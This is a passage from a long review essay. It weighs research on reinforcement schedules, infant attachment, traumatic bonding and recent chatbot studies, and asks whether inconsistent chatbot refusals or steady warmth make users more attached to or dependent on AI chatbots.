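*Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* (Costa, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of persistence in which a few students used a computer mouse to press a button for money or snacks. The researchers then replaced the mouse with a stiff button that took about 70 times as much force. Pressing held up better where rewards had come more often, but not where they had been larger. The stiff button resembles a refusal that a user can get around with some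 effort, rather than an outright end to rewards. This evidence suggests that people would put up with more trouble from a chatbot that had usually helped them than from one that had helped less often.

Hochman and Erev, in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), describe how Nevin reconciled the two findings. Partial reward weakens the behaviour by lowering the total reward, but it also slows extinction by making the period without rewards look familiar, and either effect can be stronger. Hochman and Erev also cite research on tree planters, who got less done when only some of their work earned a reward, even when the occasional rewards added up to more.

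The outcome also depends on whether one individual experiences both schedules. In most demonstrations of the extinction effect, one group receives continuous reward and another receives partial reward. Frode Svartdal, whose experiment Lowe and colleagues describe, gave the same people both schedules. A coloured light indicated which schedule was in force, and the behaviour that had been rewarded every time outlasted the behaviour that had been rewarded only sometimes. Rats in a similar experiment by Kruse and Overmier showed the usual effect, so the reversal does not always occur.

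Chatbot users are in the same position as Svartdal's participants. The bereaved woman may get help with her emails every time but a conversation about her father only on some evenings. She can compare the two, and she might give up on the conversations sooner than someone who had never had reliable help.

Some of the effect may come from the overall rate of rewards rather than their uncertainty. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in mice. One signal lasted 20 seconds on average and always ended with a sugar pellet. Another lasted 10 seconds on average and ended with a pellet half the time, so both gave an average of one pellet per 20 seconds of signal. When the pellets stopped, the mice lost interest in the food tray equally fast for both signals.

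The result came from two experiments with 31 and 16 mice, and some statistical comparisons favour "no difference" by only two or three to one. Rats do show the extinction effect under the same control, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. The mice also received their pellets without doing anything, whereas a chatbot user has to ask. The experiments are a reason for caution about attributing the effects of partial reward to uncertainty, but they don't rule the extinction effect out for users.

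People, unlike mice, also have theories about what earns a reward. In 1982 Charles Catania, Byron Matthews and Eliot Shimoff had students press buttons for points and write down guesses about how to earn them. When the experimenters awarded points for particular guesses, the students pressed at the speed their guess implied, even if it did not match the actual schedule. Similarly, a chatbot user who believes that the chatbot answers anything phrased as fiction may keep rephrasing long after this has stopped working, while one who reads that the company has banned the topic may stop the same day, regardless of how earlier attempts went. De Meyer and colleagues found a clear effect in children but still call the human evidence less clear-cut than the evidence from animals.

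### The response, the reward and the cue in a chat

Research on reinforcement schedules describes behaviour as a cue, a response made in its presence, and the reward that follows, which Podlesnik and DeLeon (2015) together call the discriminated operant. The response is easy to identify in a chat, where it is the user sending a request.

The reward is harder to identify. A programmer wants working code and can see at once whether the chatbot has provided it. The woman may want advice about sleeping or the sense that someone is listening, and a chatbot can refuse the advice while still providing company. Most refusals also offer something, such as another topic or safer information, whereas a losing play on a slot machine returns nothing.

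A refusal may therefore work more like a smaller reward than like no reward. Papini and colleagues describe starlings that were used to mealworms and then got turkey crumbs. They ate fewer crumbs than starlings that had only ever had crumbs, and they did not respond by trying harder. A helpline number might likewise disappoint someone used to long conversations more than it would a new user.

Refusals tied to a recognisable topic don't fit a random schedule, because users can learn to predict them from the topic, which is a discriminative cue. Learning to recognise such a cue also seems to reduce frustration. Pigeons flapped their wings aggressively while learning which signal meant no food, but stopped once they could tell the signals apart.

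A predictable refusal can still be unpleasant. Pigeons will peck a second key to switch off a light that means no food, although this does not bring food any sooner. But pigeons that learned to tell this light from one that means food without ever pecking at the no-food light do not switch it off. For a chatbot user, the equivalent would be knowing about a limit before running into it.

Refusals that follow a hidden filter rule still work like a random schedule for a user who cannot notice the cues that predict them. If the user discovers the rule by experimenting, the refusals become predictable without any change in the chatbot.

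### Trying again

Users come closest to playing a slot machine when they resend a borderline request unchanged or click the button that many chatbots provide for generating a new reply. The action is the same each time and takes almost no effort. The result appears within seconds, and neither the user nor the company can predict it.

How quickly a person can try again may matter. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes a simulated slot machine on which people kept gambling after the wins had stopped. Both the earlier rate of winning and the pause between plays affected how long they continued. A chatbot user can generate a new reply in far less time than they would wait for a distant partner to call, so the timing of a chat is closer to that of gambling than to that of a troubled relationship.

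A loss on a slot machine doesn't change the odds of the next play, but a failed retry with a chatbot is evidence that the request will never succeed, because chance decides only the borderline requests. A sensible user should therefore soon stop retrying. Suppose that one refused request in ten is borderline and that the chatbot would grant it half the time. A first retry then succeeds in 5 percent of cases. If it fails, the chance that the request was borderline drops from 10 to about 5 percent, and the next retry succeeds in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

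Many users will reword the request instead. Rewording differs from pressing a lever because each attempt can teach the user something. If the fifth version works, the user has probably learned which words to avoid and may need only one attempt next time. The same sequence of refusals and answers could therefore produce either a habit of asking repeatedly or a skill that makes repetition unnecessary. Companies could check their logs to see which is more common. Nobody appears to have published data on how often users retry, reword or leave after a refusal, or on whether an earlier success makes them retry more.

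### Persistence and affection

Even if refusals did work like a variable-ratio schedule, learning research would predict only that users keep asking, not that they grow fond of the chatbot. A patient may redial a doctor's office 30 times because the line is sometimes free, and feel only annoyance with the office.

In their work on behavioural momentum, Nevin and Grace also treat how fast an animal responds, how hard its responding is to disrupt, and which option it prefers as distinct effects of reward. Papini and colleagues report that rats with a free choice preferred the lever that had given more reward, but switched to the other when that reward was reduced. Similarly, a user may persist with an erratic chatbot while nothing better is available, and leave once something is.

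Attachment, in contrast, is to someone or something in particular, so offering the woman a substitute would test for it in a way that counting her messages would not. If she keeps returning because she sometimes gets a good conversation, she should quickly switch to another chatbot that offers equally good conversations every night. If she is attached to this chatbot, she will miss it even when the replacement is kinder and more reliable.

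*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analyses 318 posts by teenagers about relying too much on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. In six of them, dissatisfied users had tried similar sites, hoping to recover an experience they had lost. Six posts are few, and trying other sites could reflect attachment to a character as well as a search for reward. But these users responded to disappointment by leaving the original site, at least for a while, which a count of retries on that site would not have shown.

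Frustration is also poor evidence of affection. Hungry pigeons that unexpectedly get no food may peck at the head and throat of a nearby pigeon. The argument that unpredictable rewards lead to love needs more support than the reward schedule alone, and some people try to support it with claims about mixed treatment in animals and couples.

### Do varying replies make chatbots addictive?

*The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces*, a 2025 conference paper by Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, makes the broader claim that chatbots are addictive because their replies vary, whether or not they refuse. As summarised in *Four dark addiction patterns in AI chatbot interfaces including dopamine mechanisms* (2026), they argue that slight differences between replies create "reward uncertainty", which tends to increase dopamine release, as playing a slot machine does. Shen and Yoon also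 named notifications, the word-by-word display of replies, and empathetic, agreeable answers as addictive patterns.

Shen and Yoon inferred the link with dopamine and did not measure it in chatbot users. Later works have repeated their point, which can make it look better established than it is. For example, the review of college students relies on *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, which cites Shen and Yoon.

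The AI Genie study, by Shen, Yoon and three colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It drew on 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. Where the type was clear, 125 entries concerned people absorbed in roleplay and invented worlds, 86 concerned emotional bonds with a chatbot, and 13 concerned people who couldn't stop asking it questions. Of the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55 percent mentioned constant preoccupation, 32 percent conflict with work or other duties, 23 percent failed attempts to cut down, and 19 percent distress when not using the chatbot.

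According to the study, these people could all get exactly what they wanted with hardly any effort. The "genie" in the study's title refers to this ease, and UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) also stresses how instantly chatbots grant requests. This is close to a continuous reinforcement schedule. For people with emotional bonds to a chatbot, the study points to the chatbot's "predictable and resolute positivity", and one user describes endless compliments and company at any hour.

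The coders started with Shen and Yoon's list of suspected features. In the posts, they found agreeable replies and instant feedback, both close to items on that list. The study does not link varying replies to any of its three types. One user came close to the idea by calling the variety of new responses "unmatched", but novelty can attract people without any uncertainty about whether they will be satisfied.

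This is evidence against the slot-machine account, but it isn't strong. People don't always know what keeps them coming back, so they may not mention it. The study included only people who already thought of themselves as addicted, with no comparison group of heavy users without problems, and it sorted their complaints by an existing list of addiction symptoms. Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, whom the study cites, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists because they find too little evidence of real impairment. The posts do describe impairment, including neglected schoolwork, but they can't show how common it is or what caused it.

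Two of the quoted users had run into refusals. One was frustrated by Character.AI's filter, moved to a service without filters, and developed a compulsive sexual habit there. The other persisted despite refusals, spending a lot of time studying how to get past ChatGPT's restrictions on sexual stories, but described the attraction as having "God like powers" over a simulated world and expressed no affection for ChatGPT.

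## Inconsistent caregivers and partners

The idea that mixed treatment creates strong bonds draws on two bodies of psychological research, one on infants whose parents respond to them only some of the time, and one on animals and adults who get kindness and harshness from the same source. The research on infants is far larger, but most of it measures how well parents respond on average rather than how predictably.

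### Attachment theory and the Strange Situation

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby began to develop attachment theory in the 1950s, drawing on films he made with James and Joyce Robertson of young children in hospital without their parents. *Filming disorganized attachment* (Duschinsky and Reijman, 2016) reports that when the parents came back, the children seemed disoriented and angry, showed little affection, and were inconsolable for long spells.

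Bowlby proposed that evolution has given infants a system for staying close to a caregiver who can protect them. An infant keeps track of where the caregiver is and whether they are paying attention. If all is well, the infant plays or sleeps. If something alarms the infant, or the caregiver has been out of reach for too long, the infant stops playing and cries, smiles or crawls until the caregiver is near. Contact calms the infant, who can then go back to exploring.

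Nearly all infants become attached to a caregiver. According to *Infant—Mother Attachment* (Ainsworth, 1979), the only exceptions are babies who have had too little contact with any one caregiver. Psychologists who study infants therefore usually ask about the quality of an attachment, meaning how the baby uses the caregiver under stress, rather than its strength. On this view, a baby who screams when the mother leaves is not more attached than one who whimpers.

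Mary Ainsworth, an American-Canadian psychologist who had worked with Bowlby, designed the Strange Situation in the 1960s to bring out these differences. A one-year-old plays in an unfamiliar room while the mother sits nearby. A stranger comes in, and over about 20 minutes the mother leaves and returns twice. Observers pay most attention to the reunions.

Secure infants may cry when the mother leaves, but they go to her when she returns, calm down, and start playing again. Avoidant infants rarely cry and turn away from her when she comes back, although their heart rate and stress hormones show that the separation upset them. Resistant infants are often uneasy before anyone has left. Separation distresses them intensely, and when the mother returns they want to be held but resist contact. If she offers a toy, they tend to treat it as an attempt to fob them off. Researchers later added a disorganised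 group, more common among maltreated children, whose behaviour is contradictory or confused.

The resistant infants matter most here, because theorists attribute their behaviour to inconsistent care.

### Clinging as a strategy

Ainsworth's student Mary Main borrowed an idea from evolutionary biology to explain why infants differ in this way. Animals often have several ways to reach the same goal and use whichever suits their surroundings. *Mary Main's concept of conditional strategies* (Cassidy, Stern and colleagues, 2024) explains that Main thought infants do this unconsciously to keep a caregiver close.

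A baby whose mother usually responds only needs to signal and wait. If the mother regularly rebuffs requests for comfort, the baby is better off hiding its distress, since pleading might drive her further away. But if she is inconsistent, crying louder or clinging tighter may get her to respond. Jude Cassidy and Lisa Berlin set out this last part of the theory in a 1994 review. Similarly, baboon infants cling and suckle more when their mothers start to wean them.

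A baby who uses this strategy is always watching the mother and has little attention left for anything else. In one study that Cassidy and colleagues describe, most infants in the Strange Situation looked to their mothers less as time went on, but resistant infants looked much more once the stranger began talking to the mother, perhaps because they had lost her attention. By age three, children with this history were less likely than secure children to approach an unfamiliar playmate. Resistant infants also had the largest rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, especially if their mothers were depressed, so they were not merely acting distressed.

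Not every result fits the idea that these children are preoccupied with their caregivers, which implies that they should look longer at drawings of a mother and child. When Steven Kirsh and Cassidy tested three-year-olds, those who had been resistant as infants looked away from the drawings more than secure children did, as did avoidant children. Kirsh and Cassidy suggested that the drawings brought back painful memories. That may be right, but nobody had predicted the result.

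More importantly, these studies describe how resistant children behave, and their results would probably have been much the same if a nervous temperament had caused the behaviour. Main also considered that some parents may want a child to stay dependent. A child who acts helpless and frightened would give such a parent what they want, and the parent could reward that behaviour every time.

### How many infants, and how sensitive their mothers were

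To find out what causes the resistant pattern, researchers have to observe how babies are cared for at home. Ainsworth's team did this in Baltimore, visiting families for several hours at a time throughout the baby's first year. They also tested 23 of these babies in the Strange Situation. Four were resistant, so the original evidence about the mothers of resistant infants comes from four women.

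It doesn't single out inconsistency either. Ainsworth found that mothers of secure babies were more responsive than mothers of avoidant or resistant babies. The less responsive mothers ignored their babies' signals or answered them late or inappropriately, which she thought left the babies "not knowing what to expect". Mothers of avoidant babies also had a deep dislike of close physical contact, but Ainsworth mentioned no equivalent distinguishing trait in mothers of resistant babies. Duschinsky and Reijman describe the mothers of resistant babies as not contingent in their responses, meaning that what they did depended too little on what the baby had just signalled.

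The babies' temperaments may also have contributed. Ainsworth cited two studies suggesting that resistant infants could be "difficult" from birth, though she still thought that the mother's behaviour explained most of the differences in her own sample. According to Duschinsky and Reijman, a baby's pattern with one parent does not predict its pattern with the other. That is hard to explain by temperament alone. Ainsworth conceded that a difficult baby with an overstretched mother may be the most likely to become anxious.

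The resistant pattern has remained rare in later, far larger samples. *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023) combined more than 285 studies of 20,720 parent-child pairs and found it in 10.2 percent. *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* (McIntosh, Opie and colleagues, 2023) found it in 9 percent of Australian one-year-olds and 6 percent of four-year-olds. A typical study of 100 families therefore has about ten resistant infants, and Cassidy and colleagues give this as the reason so few studies can test ideas about them.

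Researchers have much better evidence about sensitivity, which means noticing a child's signals, reading them correctly, and responding promptly and suitably. In 1997, Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn combined the existing studies and found a correlation of .24 between mothers' sensitivity and infants' security, far weaker than in Ainsworth's small sample. *Maternal and paternal sensitivity* (2024) found a nearly identical correlation of .25 across 22,914 parent-child pairs, and Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Research Review*, got the same result by pooling earlier meta-analyses.

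Researchers disagree about how strong this association is. O'Neill, Badovinac and colleagues (2021), in *The longitudinal and concurrent relationship between caregiver sensitivity and preschool attachment*, call De Wolff and van IJzendoorn's result a medium effect. *Attachment Goes to Court*, an article on custody disputes, calls a correlation of .24 small to moderate and warns against judging parents by their children's attachment. A correlation of .25 means that differences in sensitivity statistically account for about 6 percent of the differences in security. Imprecise measurement must be part of the reason the correlation isn't higher, since researchers often watch a mother for only a few minutes. De Wolff and van IJzendoorn also found that other aspects of parenting, such as warmth and emotional support, were about as strongly linked to security.

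The correlations for the separate patterns are more revealing:

| Pattern | Share of infants | Correlation with mother's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 51.6 percent | .26 |
| Avoidant | 14.7 percent | −.24 |
| Disorganised | 23.5 percent | −.19 |
| Resistant | 10.2 percent | −.12 |

Caregiver sensitivity is least informative about infants with the resistant pattern, who are supposed to be reacting to inconsistent care. Correlations tend to be smaller for rare categories, but the resistant pattern isn't rare enough for that to explain the whole gap.

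### Low sensitivity and inconsistency

This weak correlation looks like bad news for the theory, but it may be partly a consequence of measuring the wrong thing. Suppose one mother responds to nine of her baby's cries in ten, a second to five in ten, and a third to one in ten. If p is the share she answers, the uncertainty about any single cry can be expressed as its variance,

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 for the second mother and 0.09 for the other two. The third mother is the least sensitive of the three, yet her baby can predict her as well as the first mother's baby can.

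If unpredictability causes the resistant pattern, resistant infants should be most common among mothers in the middle of the range and avoidant infants among those at the bottom. An ordinary correlation measures only straight-line trends, so it would be weak for resistant infants whether unpredictability mattered a great deal or hardly at all.

In one Canadian sample, mothers of avoidant children had the highest average sensitivity scores, contrary to the expected order. Tchalova, Lydon and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in the mu-opioid receptor gene (OPRM1)*, rated mothers' sensitivity on a nine-point scale when their children were 18 months old and assessed the children's attachment at three years. Mothers of avoidant children averaged 6.7, mothers of secure children 6.3 and mothers of resistant children 5.7. However, only 13 of the 223 children were avoidant, so the high average for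 their mothers could easily be due to chance.

Tchalova and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some children react to insensitive care by clinging. Lower caregiver sensitivity raised the odds of the resistant pattern only in children with one variant of a gene for an opioid receptor, which is part of the brain's system for handling pain and comfort. That would help explain why the overall correlation is so low. But only eight of the 32 resistant children carried the variant, and findings of this type have often failed to replicate.

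Few researchers have tried to measure unpredictability directly. Holmberg, Kataja and colleagues (2022), in *The Connection and Development of Unpredictability and Sensitivity in Maternal Care*, filmed 356 Finnish mothers playing with their children at 30 months, including 103 whom they had also filmed at 8 months. At each moment they noted whether the mother was giving the child something to hear, see or feel. Three kinds of signal, each present or absent, make eight possible combinations. The researchers then calculated how hard it was to guess which combination would come next, using a measure called the entropy rate:

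H = −Σ_i π_i Σ_j p_ij log₂(p_ij)

Here π_i is the share of changes that start from combination i, and p_ij is the chance that combination j comes next. A mother who always speaks, then strokes the child, then holds up a toy has an entropy rate of zero. A mother who is equally likely to move to any of the seven other combinations has the maximum entropy rate, log₂ 7 (about 2.8 bits).

Unpredictability and sensitivity were only modestly related. Mothers became more predictable on average between the two ages, while their sensitivity stayed the same. Those with more symptoms of depression and anxiety were less sensitive to their toddlers but no less predictable. Other studies that Holmberg and colleagues cite link unpredictable signals to poorer cognitive development, even after allowing for sensitivity.

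So unpredictability is a real and separate feature of care, but Holmberg and colleagues did not examine its effect on attachment. Their measure also differs from the inconsistency in Cassidy and Berlin's theory. A mother who switches at random between talking and showing toys might still answer every cry, while one who plays in a steady rhythm might ignore half the crying. Researchers have not settled how to define or measure unpredictability, according to the theoretical review *Assessing unpredictability in caregiver-child relationships*.

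### Too much consistency

Rigid care may be harmful, as unpredictable care may be. *Mutual Sensitivity Between Caregivers Predicts Infant Affective State During Video Chat* (Roche, Piper and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Erika Lunkenheimer, Beatrice Beebe and others that links rigid caregiving to poorer development. For example, a father who keeps bouncing a baby after it has turned away and begun to fuss is being very consistent while ignoring the baby.

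Caregivers seem to help infants by responding to their signals in a stable way. The baby can easily predict when such a caregiver will play or stop, because it can feel whether it wants to play or stop. To an observer who can't feel this difference, the caregiver may look changeable. In learning research, the baby's signal would be called a discriminative cue.

The evidence is best for sensitivity, but even there it remains uncertain how much of the association with secure attachment is causal. Raby (2026), in *Synthesizing five decades of research on sensitive caregiving*, notes that causal conclusions need randomised trials. According to *Attachment Goes to Court*, some programmes that taught parents to respond more sensitively have also moved children from insecure to secure attachment. That supports a causal role for sensitivity. But a parent who learns to respond more often usually becomes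 more predictable as well, so either change, or both, could explain the children's improvement. A trial of consistency alone would have to make parents steadier without making them more responsive, and nobody seems to have run one.

### Puppies and monkeys

Experiments on animals can go further, because researchers can decide exactly how to treat them. Alan Fisher's unpublished 1955 doctoral thesis is an early and often repeated example. Fisher kept puppies largely isolated except during sessions with a person, who was always kind to one group, punished a second for coming close, and was kind to a third on some occasions and punished it on others. By later accounts, the third group became the most dependent on people of the three.

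Leonard Rosenblum and Harry Harlow reported something similar in 1963. They raised a small number of infant rhesus monkeys with cloth-covered dummies in place of mothers. Some of the dummies occasionally blew a blast of compressed air at the infant. Infants with these dummies spent more time clinging to them than infants with harmless dummies did.

Both results have a simpler explanation than unpredictability. In Bowlby's theory, a frightened infant seeks its attachment figure even when that figure caused the fright. The air blast frightened the monkey, and the dummy was the only soft thing in the cage. A blast at the same time every day might have made the monkey cling just as hard. To find out, Rosenblum and Harlow would have needed a group that got the same number of blasts on a regular schedule or after a warning.

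Fisher's design has a similar gap. The first group was only petted, the second was only punished, and the third was both petted and punished, so the third group's result could come from receiving both treatments rather than from not knowing which was next. The puppies were also captive and had almost no other company. A dog that can go to a kinder person, or to its litter, might well do so. Researchers appear never to have repeated either experiment with the missing comparisons, and an ethics committee today would be unlikely to let them.

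Tchalova and colleagues describe a more recent experiment, on absence rather than cruelty, in which Christina Barr and colleagues separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers and reunited them four times. All the infants reacted similarly on the first day of separation. After that, infants with an opioid receptor gene variant similar to a human one cried more with each separation, while the others cried less. At reunions, the infants with the variant also spent more and more time seeking contact with their mothers and less with the rest of the group.

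This is closer to having a caregiver who is only sometimes available. It suggests that repeated loss can intensify clinging in some individuals, while others get used to it. Barr and colleagues did not compare regular with irregular separations, so the effect of unpredictability is again unknown.

### Women who had left abusive partners

Donald Dutton and Susan Painter applied the idea to human couples in 1981 with their theory of traumatic bonding, which was meant to explain why many women feel drawn to men who have beaten them. They argued that the bond forms when one partner has much more power than the other and the abuse comes and goes, with periods of affection or remorse in between. Relief at the end of each episode makes the affection more rewarding, and because the good periods arrive irregularly, the partial reinforcement extinction effect should make the attachment slow to fade.

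They tested the theory in 1993 with 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of them physically abusive and 25 emotionally abusive. The women answered questions shortly after leaving and again six months later. Those who described more extreme swings between good and bad treatment, and a greater imbalance of power, felt more attached to their former partners. Attachment had fallen by about 27 percent after six months. The total amount of abuse, the swings in treatment and the power imbalance together accounted for 55 percent of the variation in the women's attachment at that point.

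This figure is much larger than the 6 percent for sensitivity in infancy, but the two are not comparable. In the infancy research, trained observers rated the mothers and separately classified the infants. Dutton and Painter took both measures from the same women, who were looking back on a relationship that had just ended. A woman who still misses her partner may remember the good periods as better than they were, so her attachment would make the swings look more extreme. Three factors together also account for the 55 percent, so intermittency's share might be small or large.

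Every woman in the study had left an abusive partner, so the study offers no comparison with women who left kind but unreliable partners or with women who never got away. Fear could also have produced some of what looks like attachment. A person in danger has good reason to think constantly about whoever is causing it and to feel grateful when they relent. Traumatic bonding is now a common concept in work on domestic violence, but no close replication seems to have separated the unpredictability of abuse from its severity.

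A three-week study of less troubled couples by Tchalova and colleagues bears on a milder version of the claim. People with the opioid receptor variant felt less secure when their partners reported having been quarrelsome, and their sense of security dropped more than that of people without the variant. The study does not show that they loved their partners more because of the quarrelsome behaviour.

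### Uncertainty about being liked

In an experiment published in 2011 that did not involve fear, Erin Whitchurch, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert told 47 female students at the University of Virginia that male students at other universities had viewed their Facebook profiles and rated how much they would like them. Each woman then saw the profiles of four of these men, all of them invented. The researchers told one group that these men had liked them best, a second that the men had given them average ratings, and a third that either could be true.

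The women were more attracted to men who had rated them highly than to men who had rated them as average. But women who didn't know how the men had rated them were the most attracted. They also reported thinking about the men more, which Whitchurch and colleagues saw as a possible reason for the stronger attraction.

In one respect, this study is the best designed of the group. The uncertain women had received worse news on average than the women who knew they were liked best, so a higher rate of reward can't explain their attraction. But each group had only about 16 women, and they were judging strangers they had learned about minutes earlier. Uncertainty about a new person is interesting, but that interest may wear off. The men also never treated the women inconsistently. The women were missing only one fact, while someone with an unreliable partner has seen plenty of the partner's behavior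 and can't find a pattern in it.

Later research has not consistently supported the finding. In 2018 Gurit Birnbaum, Harry Reis and colleagues reported six studies of strangers meeting online and of established couples. People found the other person more sexually desirable when they felt sure of that person's interest than when they were uncertain. Birnbaum and colleagues suggested that people protect themselves from rejection by losing desire for someone who may not want them.

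In 2014, Xianchi Dai, Ping Dong and Jayson Jia reported two studies of playing hard to get that may reconcile the two results. When someone acted cool, people already committed to pursuing that person wanted them more but liked them less, while people without that commitment both wanted and liked them less. Research on dependence separates wanting from liking in much the same way. The finding would mean that uncertainty intensifies a pursuit already under way but does little to start one.

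### Predictions for other relationships

The theory and evidence give some support to the prediction that an unpredictable partner or caregiver makes people more watchful and quicker to protest. The reasoning is sound, and resistant infants do behave this way. It is less clear that inconsistency is the cause, because researchers have rarely measured it separately from low responsiveness, and the few who have did not then measure attachment. If the prediction is right, it should hold most clearly for people who are already sensitive to rejection, while many others should get used to the inconsistency or withdraw.

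The prediction that people will become more attached has weaker support. Infants also bond with consistent caregivers, and attachment theory treats a resistant infant's clinging as a sign of insecurity, not of a stronger bond. In the studies where mixed treatment seemed to strengthen a bond, the subjects were in danger, had nowhere else to go, or both. Someone who is free to leave and has nothing to fear might respond differently. The only experiment here that created new attraction was among strangers, and it did so for only a few minutes.

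Attachment research, unlike learning research, also predicts that a child whose caregiver refuses comfort every time will become avoidant, which means the child stops asking and hides the need. Consistent rejection would reduce clinging without making the child more secure. Researchers who compared only how often people ask for comfort could mistake this for an improvement.

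## Whether users attach to a chatbot as to a caregiver or partner

Research on infants and couples applies to chatbots only if people form the same sort of bond with a chatbot. To judge this, psychologists look mainly at whether a person turns to the chatbot for closeness and comfort and suffers when they lose it. Strong feelings alone don't establish such a bond, since people also have strong feelings about things like football clubs.

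### Signs of attachment

Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio asked 56 Chinese adults who had used AI six questions that psychologists normally use to find out which people someone is attached to (*Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships*, 2025). Three-quarters would count on AI for advice, and 45 percent disliked being away from it. But only 23 percent included it among those they most liked to spend time with, 20 percent wanted to be with it when upset, and 16 percent would want to tell it first about a success.

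The paper's headline figures look more impressive. Yang and Oshio grouped the questions in pairs and counted AI as serving a function if a person said yes to either question. By this method, 77 percent (43 people) used AI as a safe haven, meaning a source of comfort in distress. But 42 of the 43 had said yes to the question about advice, which people also get from solicitors and search engines. The 75 percent reported for the secure base does not fit the answers. Nine people said yes to one of its questions and 22 to the other, so the figure can be at most 31 out of 56, or 55 percent.

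Yang and Oshio then developed a seven-item questionnaire about attachment to AI, with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four items measure anxiety, such as wishing that the AI's feelings were as strong as one's own, and three measure avoidance, such as preferring not to be too close to it. Among 242 adults, the average was 3.95 for avoidance and 2.26 for anxiety, which suggests that most of them did not crave affection from AI.

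None of the four anxiety items measures worry about being refused. Yang and Oshio thought that people seldom fear abandonment by AI, because it is always available and "incapable of voluntary withdrawal or rejection". But a user may well feel rejected when a chatbot refuses to talk about their dead father, even though the chatbot has not chosen to withdraw. Someone who spends the afternoon wondering whether the chatbot will talk to them tonight could still score low on anxiety, so the questionnaire may miss the worry that inconsistent refusals are supposed to cause.

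Signs of attachment are stronger among people who use apps built for companionship. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than that of a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet's. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other objects of attachment only partly share. A treasured object is always there but cannot answer. A celebrity has a mind but does not know the fan exists, and a friend can sympathise but is sometimes busy or critical. A companion app answers at any hour, seems to understand, and rarely finds fault. The evidence is weakest that chatbots serve as a secure base. One six-week trial found that students with a wellness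 chatbot came to feel more connected to their university, but studies of this kind rarely compare the chatbot with other sources of support.

If De Freitas is right that companion chatbots attract people through constant availability and approval, refusals should make them less attractive, because a refusal interrupts both. Unreliable support may still make people anxious, but on this account a steady chatbot offers more of what attracts people than an erratic one does.

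### Anxious people and their use of chatbots

People with anxious attachment seem to use chatbots more emotionally, but not more often. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, gave 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 a standard questionnaire about their romantic relationships and analysed many of their chat histories. Participants with more anxious attachment reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT, such as relief after discussing personal matters (a correlation of .40), and more trust in its information. Attachment anxiety had almost no correlation with the number of messages they sent (.05).

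Wang and colleagues also read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users. Of these, 59 were about homework or technical help, and 13 expressed feelings, including "Can you please love me?" Yang and Oshio likewise found almost no correlation between how often people used AI and their anxiety about AI (−.03) or other people (−.04).

Anxiously attached people may still be more prone to harmful use of AI. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey in which they tended to form emotional bonds with AI, and those bonds were associated with problematic use. The bonds were strongest among those who also tended to see technology as human.

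The surveys measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether chatbots make people anxious. It is more likely that people who were already anxious sought comfort from a chatbot, because the questionnaires measure fears of abandonment by partners, which in most adults predate chatbot use. Attachment styles can change, though, especially in young adulthood, so chatbot use could also increase anxiety.

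De Freitas also cites research by Lucas Keefer and colleagues suggesting that people attach to objects to make up for close others they cannot count on. If chatbots attract people for this reason, the inconsistent caregiver is a human being, and the chatbot appeals because it is steady. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) quotes a student who said that ChatGPT was "instantly responsive to me and never makes me feel disappointed". However, the study included only seven students, and none identified as anxiously attached.

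Following people over time helps establish which came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use social chatbots more, which supports selection. But increased chatbot use also predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. Loneliness is not the same as anxious attachment, and nobody appears to have checked whether attachment anxiety rises over months of use, or whether it rises more in users of chatbots that refuse inconsistently.

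People's anxiety about other people is only weakly related to their anxiety about AI. Yang and Oshio found a correlation of .17 between the two, so one statistically accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the other. The chatbot's behaviour could explain some of the remaining variation, but so could many other factors.

### A month with a chatbot of fixed warmth

To get round the problem of selection, researchers have to decide who talks to which chatbot. Kirk and colleagues did this in the largest experiment so far on attachment to AI. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and identified a pattern in its internal activity that went with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, professing emotions, claiming to have had experiences, and taking an interest in the user. They then added a multiple of this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model was writing:

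h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's normal internal activity, v is the steering vector, and λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it warmer and more sociable, and negative values make it colder and more formal. Kirk and colleagues used five settings between −1 and +1, and checked with 297 other people that each increase in λ made the model seem more relationship-seeking without making it less coherent.

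In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person's setting stayed the same throughout. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other adults had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

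| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Warm settings compared with cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | No reliable difference | No reliable change in the gap |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher | Fell in all groups, fastest with warm settings |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher | Rose in all groups, fastest with warm settings |

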